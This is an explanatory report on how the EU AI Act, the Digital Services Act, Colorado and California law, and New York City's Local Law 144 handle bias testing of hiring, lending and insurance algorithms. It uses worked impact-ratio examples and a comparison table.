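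The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair disparities, keep written records, oversee its algorithms and report to the attorney general. Unlike the Meta agreement, which centers on one public target, it relies on a continuing process. That suits a lender whose models change, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the disparities have shrunk.

Private plaintiffs have also won binding terms. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants, alleging that its scores harmed Black and Hispanic people who paid with housing vouchers. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent paid about $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders unless an independent organization had validated the score for fairness.

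### European rulings on job advertisements

In Europe, tests by outsiders with no access to Meta's internal data have led to findings against the company. The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook ads for real jobs without targeting either sex. Facebook's own statistics showed that, in the Netherlands, more than nine in ten of the people shown an ad for a receptionist were women, while an ad for a mechanic went overwhelmingly to men.

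Facebook's uneven mix of men and women can't explain why two ads with the same settings reached such different audiences, and neither can any difference in how much time men and women spend on the site. A difference in what they tend to click on might explain it. The legal question is whether Meta may use that difference to decide who sees a job ad.

In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's system indirectly discriminated by sex and that the company had not justified this. France's Defender of Rights, an independent official who investigates discrimination, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 after a complaint based on the same kind of test. Neither body can fine Meta or order it to change its system, so the immediate effect was to put pressure on the company, as Gender Shades had done to the vendors it audited. A claimant could still use the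 findings in court.

Such tests also carry more weight under European law. In a claim of indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, the company must prove that it did not discriminate once the claimant presents facts that suggest it did. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, women at a Danish company could show that they earned less on average but could not see how the company set pay, so the EU's highest court required the employer to prove that its system was fair. Under that approach, a vendor that kept its scoring secret would have to explain a measured disparity, whereas the applicants suing Workday under US law still have to prove that its software caused one.

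## Laws that let a regulator act on test results

A discrimination case begins after someone has been harmed and has found enough evidence to sue. Some newer laws let a regulator demand a company's own tests and order it to change the product, as authorities already do with unsafe toys and machines. The European Union has the most complete law of this kind, but its main duties for hiring and lending products don't apply yet.

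### What the EU AI Act asks vendors to test

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. These include tools for analyzing CVs and assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) noted. Article 10 governs the data that a provider uses to train, validate and test such a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an official copy of the current text, the provider must:

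- use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors;
- examine the data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination;
- take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases;
- identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them.

The article sets no impact ratio, error rate or other number. The provider must describe in its technical documentation how it measured potentially discriminatory effects and include dated, signed test reports, but it chooses the measure. It might report equal error rates for men and women when an authority wants equal selection rates, and the two often conflict.

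For hiring, lending and most other high-risk uses, the provider also judges its own compliance, and no outsider has to check its work before the product goes on sale. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its documentation with the law's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the product in an EU database.

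A provider may decide that its product falls outside the high-risk rules even though it serves a listed purpose, for instance because it only does a minor preparatory task. The European Commission wanted to stop requiring these providers to register, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that lawmakers kept the requirement. The provider must also write down its reasoning before selling the product, and a national authority can ask to see it.

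This registration requirement improves on New York City's approach, where an employer that decides Local Law 144 doesn't apply leaves no public record of the decision. A provider could still break the law by not registering, but one that registers an exemption identifies its system to the authorities. The provider of a résumé screener would have trouble claiming the exemption anyway, because the Act treats a system that serves a listed purpose as high-risk whenever it profiles people.

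### When an outside body must check

The rules are stricter for some biometric products, including software that identifies people at a distance, sorts them into categories or infers their emotions. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of these products can assess their own products only if they have fully applied official technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body (an organization that a national authority has approved to assess products) must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation.

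The provider may choose any notified body, which recreates the conflict of interest that affected Gujarat's pollution auditors. However, a public authority must do any required outside assessment of a system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. That rule would remove the commercial relationship between vendor and assessor in cases like the UK police database, although the UK is no longer in the EU.

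The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, whether or not an outsider was involved in the first one. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, even if the system keeps learning from new data. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and other uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the outside assessments.

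### Inspection, correction and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, enforce most of these rules. Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives them full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

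That is far more than a Local Law 144 auditor gets from a spreadsheet of past applicants. An authority could recalculate the provider's results, split them by job or look for records the provider left out. But the information is confidential, so a rejected applicant or an outside researcher wouldn't see it. National equality bodies can get the information when they need it for their work, and the amending regulation of 2026 requires authorities to supply it in a machine-readable format. These bodies could help an authority that knows product safety but has little experience with discrimination.

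The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out what happens if an authority has good reason to think a system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act.
2. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The company has at most 15 working days, or less if product law sets a shorter period.
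3. If the company doesn't act adequately, the authority restricts or bans the system in its country and notifies the Commission and other member states.
4. If none of them objects within three months, the restriction counts as justified, and other countries must take suitable measures too.

Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority can order changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. This matters for bias because a provider could examine its data carefully, document everything and still sell a tool that unfairly rejects women.

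Fines for breaching most high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. The amending regulation extended the lower limit to slightly larger firms, which it calls small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €3 million, while a large company with the same turnover would face a maximum of €15 million.

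### A delay and a gap for older products

None of the duties on high-risk hiring products was in force in December 2026. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them less than a week before then (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties on high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

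Lawmakers defending the delay pointed out that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the law. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what a good bias test looked like, and some countries would have had nobody to check them. These reasons are fair, but applicants wait longer for protection because public bodies missed their own deadlines.

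An exemption for older products may matter more than the delay. Operators of high-risk systems already on the market by the new date will be exempt from the Act unless the systems' design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the exemption depends on whether at least one unit of the product was on the market in time. A vendor that launches a résumé screener in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, while a competitor that launches an identical product two months later would have to meet all of them.

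Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems' design doesn't change, but tools for private employers have no such deadline. Most vendors update their software regularly, so many will eventually lose the exemption. But they will have a reason to describe each update as minor, and authorities will have to decide whether retraining a model or switching to a new language model changes the "design".

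The authorities' powers took effect before the duties they are supposed to enforce. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, the correction procedure has applied since 2 August 2026. But an authority investigating a biased résumé screener now could not fault the provider for not complying with Article 10, and the provider of an older product would argue that the high-risk rules don't cover that product.

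### Colorado repeals its duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado passed the first broad US law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess each system's impact every year. The law set no passing score, but unlike Local Law 144, it would have required deployers to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days if they discovered that a system had discriminated.

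The Colorado AI Act never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and a judge approved a joint request to pause enforcement, according to LawFuel. The legislature then replaced the law by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation, and also mentions federal pressure on the states and the EU's agreement to delay its own rules.

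Colorado's new law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions about people, and Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* confirms that this includes job applicants. The law drops the yearly impact assessments and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* summarizes the remaining requirements as mainly transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

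A company must make disclosures after an adverse outcome. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes an adverse outcome as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them materially worse terms. The disclosures would help a rejected applicant who currently doesn't know that software was involved. They wouldn't show whether the software rejects women or older people more often, because nobody has to measure that.

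The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but lawyers disagree about how firm the date is. Skadden says the date is conditional on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* treats the rules as a separate duty with the same deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could also delay the law.

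Cunningham and Witt report that Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, will similarly require employers to tell applicants and employees which tool they use, what it is for and what data it analyzes. Lawmakers modeled parts of the law on Local Law 144 but left out the bias audit and dropped an earlier requirement to explain the main reasons for an adverse decision. Illinois officials drafted detailed rules on notifying people about AI in employment decisions, then postponed them in June 2026.

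### Federal pressure on state laws

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI in this way. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to identify state and local AI rules that hold back innovation or conflict with federal policy, and to challenge them, in court if necessary. He also directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to bring the challenges. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the order specifically mentions state measures on algorithmic discrimination.

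State laws stay in force unless Congress overrides them or a court finds they conflict with federal law or the Constitution, so Colorado, California and New York City can keep enforcing their rules. Cunningham and Witt still described the federal position as uncertain in August 2026.

The order may have changed state law anyway. Skadden thinks Colorado probably replaced its act in response to the federal moves. The timing fits, but many Colorado businesses and politicians had wanted to weaken the act since 2024, and the legislature had delayed it once before the order. Federal pressure probably helped these existing critics more than it won over new ones.

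### Colorado's numerical test for insurers

Colorado has a separate, more demanding law for insurers. The 2021 statute bars them from unfairly discriminating through their use of outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, or models built on such data. The use is unfair only if the data or model correlates with a protected trait and produces a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait, beyond what the insurer's expected costs reasonably explain.

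In September 2023, the state's Division of Insurance drafted a step-by-step test for life insurers:

1. The insurer estimates each applicant's race or ethnicity with a version of BISG that also uses first names.
2. It compares approval rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. It can adjust for a short list of factors, including age, sex, tobacco use and the type and size of the policy.
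3. It also compares the prices that approved customers pay per $1,000 of coverage.
4. If a difference is statistically significant and reaches 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% in price, the insurer tests its outside data to find which variables contribute to it.
5. If the results show unfair discrimination, the insurer must fix the problem. It reports its testing to the division every year.

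This procedure settles many of the choices that New York leaves to employers and auditors. The insurer can't leave out applicants who never stated their race or pick whichever measure looks best. The regulator receives the result, and a bad result leads to another test and then to a correction. An insurer that broke the rules could face a fine, an order to stop or the loss of its license.

The 5-point limit is a different standard from the four-fifths rule, and the two can disagree. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 applications from each group and makes no adjustments:

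| | White approved | Black approved | Gap | Ratio | Further testing under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product that most applicants get | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 0.93 | Yes |
| Product that few applicants get | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 0.60 | No |

Both gaps are statistically significant (*z* > 3). The 5-point limit works well for ordinary life insurance, where insurers approve most applicants. A hiring regulator that used the same limit would miss large disparities in jobs that few applicants get.

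The test was still a draft in late 2025. The division's binding rules cover governance. They require insurers to document their models, assign responsibility for them and have a process for detecting unfair discrimination. These rules have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and the division extended them to car and health insurers in October 2025. Colorado can already inspect how insurers manage their models, but the numbers in the draft aren't binding unless the division adopts them.

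### California's privacy rules

California regulates automated decisions through privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, issued the rules, as Pillsbury notes. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the rules on notices and people's rights. Significant decisions include those about hiring, lending, housing, education and healthcare.

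From that date, a business must tell people before it uses the technology on them, explain on request how it reached a decision about them and, in many cases, let them opt out. An employer can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person with authority to change the decision. It can also refuse if it uses the tool only to assess whether someone can do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the second exception would be wise to have a bias test, although the rules don't prescribe one.

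The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A tool falls outside them if a person understands its output, reviews it along with other information and has authority to change the decision. This test is clearer than New York's comparison of weights, since an employer has to show what its reviewer actually does. But it also exempts a ranking tool that strongly influences recruiters who read every application.

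A business must also write a risk assessment that weighs the benefits of using the technology against harms such as discrimination. Assessments for uses that began before 2026 are due by the end of 2027. Starting in April 2028, the business sends the agency only summary information, but the agency or the state's attorney general can require it to hand over the full assessment within 30 days. The rules' stated goal is to restrict or stop uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits, but they don't order a business to stop when its own assessment finds that they do.

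Fines run up to $2,663 for each violation and $7,988 for each intentional one. They could add up quickly if the agency counted each applicant as a separate violation. But the fines would be for a missing notice or assessment, not for a disparity.

### What yearly audits of large platforms have achieved

Europe has several years of experience with mandatory audits that companies commission. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including discrimination. Each year they must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes unless the opinion is "positive".

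The platform then has a month to write a report on how it will respond to the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation, but must give reasons and describe any alternative. It sends everything to the European Commission and publishes a version with confidential parts removed. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Auditors generally found that platforms met most of their duties, but several gave a negative overall opinion, which can result from failing a single duty. Hiring an auditor therefore doesn't guarantee a favorable report. Platforms promised to make many of the recommended changes but disputed some of the auditors' interpretations of the law.

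It is harder to show that the audits led to enforcement. In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, for misleading blue check marks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. None of these violations concerned bias. The Commission had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any audit report was public. Its first cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta also predate the reports, so the audits didn't start any of these cases, though they may have added evidence.

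The audits have been least informative about the duties most closely related to bias. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a platform has a working complaint form, but has to judge whether the platform took reasonable steps against discrimination, starting from benchmarks the platform itself supplies. An outside test, like the job advertisements Global Witness bought on Facebook, can answer that question more directly.

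Despite this, the EU plans to rely on the system for AI too. Under the amending regulation, a very large platform's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" when authorities assess AI built into the platform. The Commission's AI Office keeps its power to investigate separately, which it will need if the audits miss a problem.

### One impact ratio under three laws

Suppose a résumé screener advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women for the same job. The impact ratio is 0.7, and the gap is too large to be due to chance (*z* = 4.6). In New York City, an employer that publishes this ratio and gives the required notices owes no penalty. Elsewhere, the legal consequences depend on the jurisdiction and the date.

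**European Union.** In December 2026, the ratio triggers no high-risk duty under the AI Act, though ordinary discrimination law applies. From December 2027, the vendor of a newly launched screener would have to take appropriate measures against any bias likely to lead to illegal discrimination. An employer with reason to think the tool endangers applicants' rights would have to stop using it and inform the vendor and the authority. The authority could order a correction within 15 working days and seek a fine, but the authority would first have to show a breach or a risk to fundamental rights. The vendor could reply that the ratio reflects a real difference in qualifications.

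Colorado's 2024 act would have required an employer that concluded the tool had discriminated to report the discrimination to the attorney general. The law that replaces it attaches no consequence to the ratio itself. From January 2027, the employer would have to give rejected applicants disclosures and access to human review.

Human review would help some of them but might not reduce the disparity much. If a tenth of the rejected men and women ask for a review and a third of those reviews succeed, about 23 more men and 26 more women advance. The ratio rises only from 0.70 to 0.73 (0.236 / 0.323).

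**California.** The state's privacy rules on automated decisions don't apply to the screener if recruiters properly review each decision. Without that review, the employer must give notice from January 2027 and would have to consider the disparity in its risk assessment. It could refuse opt-outs on the ground that the tool doesn't discriminate, but the ratio would make that risky. The employer could be fined for breaking these rules, but not for the ratio itself. The state's civil rights rules on hiring software, which treat anti-bias testing as evidence, would probably matter more to this employer.

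Only the EU law would let a regulator order a vendor to fix its product based on test results, and that power depends on rules that are still a year away.

### Fixed thresholds and flexible duties

A numerical threshold tells companies what they have to achieve, and it is easy to enforce because an official with the data can check it quickly. The main objection is that companies will improve the number without fixing the problem, as happened in Gujarat, where the result was false pollution readings.

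Companies can also do this without falsifying anything. The insurer that approved 80% of white applicants and 74% of Black applicants had 1,000 applicants in each group. If it could divide them equally among ten products and test each product separately, every test would cover 100 people per group. The gap would still be 6 points, but *z* would fall from 3.2 to about 1.0, so no product would need further testing. Both splitting and pooling records can hide a disparity. A rule with a threshold therefore has to specify which records the company combines, or require it to report both the combined and the separate results.

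Flexible duties, such as a duty to take "appropriate measures", avoid some of these tricks. A company can't satisfy them just by reaching a ratio of 0.80, and an authority can expect more from a vendor with millions of applicants than from a small startup. But the authority has to prove that the company did too little. Suppose a vendor raises its ratio from 0.70 to 0.75 and says going further would make the tool less accurate. To win, the authority would need staff who could build a fairer version or show that one exists. Upstart and its monitor spent years on a similar question without agreeing, and New York City's department admitted it lacked this kind of expertise.

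Thresholds and flexible duties work better together. A law can use a threshold to set when a company must investigate and report, and a flexible duty to govern what it must do about the cause. Colorado's draft for insurers comes close to this, because a gap of 5 points leads to more testing rather than directly to a penalty, but a gap of 4.9 points ends the inquiry. A regulator could keep the power to examine smaller gaps, which would give companies less reason to stay just under the threshold. Companies would then have less certainty, and the regulator would still need enough staff to read their reports.

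| Law | Who tests | Standard | Who sees the result | After a bad result | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk hiring tools | Vendor | Appropriate measures against bias; no number | Authorities, on request | Correction, withdrawal or recall; fines | No; duties start 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems | Vendor, or an outside body if standards are missing or not fully applied | Same | Outside body, if used, and authorities | Same | No; same date |
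| Colorado AI law of 2026 | Nobody has to | None for bias | No test result to see | Disclosures and human review for individuals | No; due 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado insurance rules | Insurer | Draft: significant gap of 5 points in approvals or 5% in price | State insurance division | Draft: more testing, then correction | Governance rules yes; test still a draft in late 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Business assesses risks; no set bias test | Benefits weighed against harms | State agency, on request | No automatic duty to stop | Partly; notices and opt-outs start 1 January 2027 |
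| EU Digital Services Act | Auditor hired by the platform | Compliance with the law's duties | Commission; public sees an edited version | Platform must respond; Commission may investigate and fine | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Auditor hired by the employer | Impact ratio, with no minimum | Public sees a summary | None | Yes |
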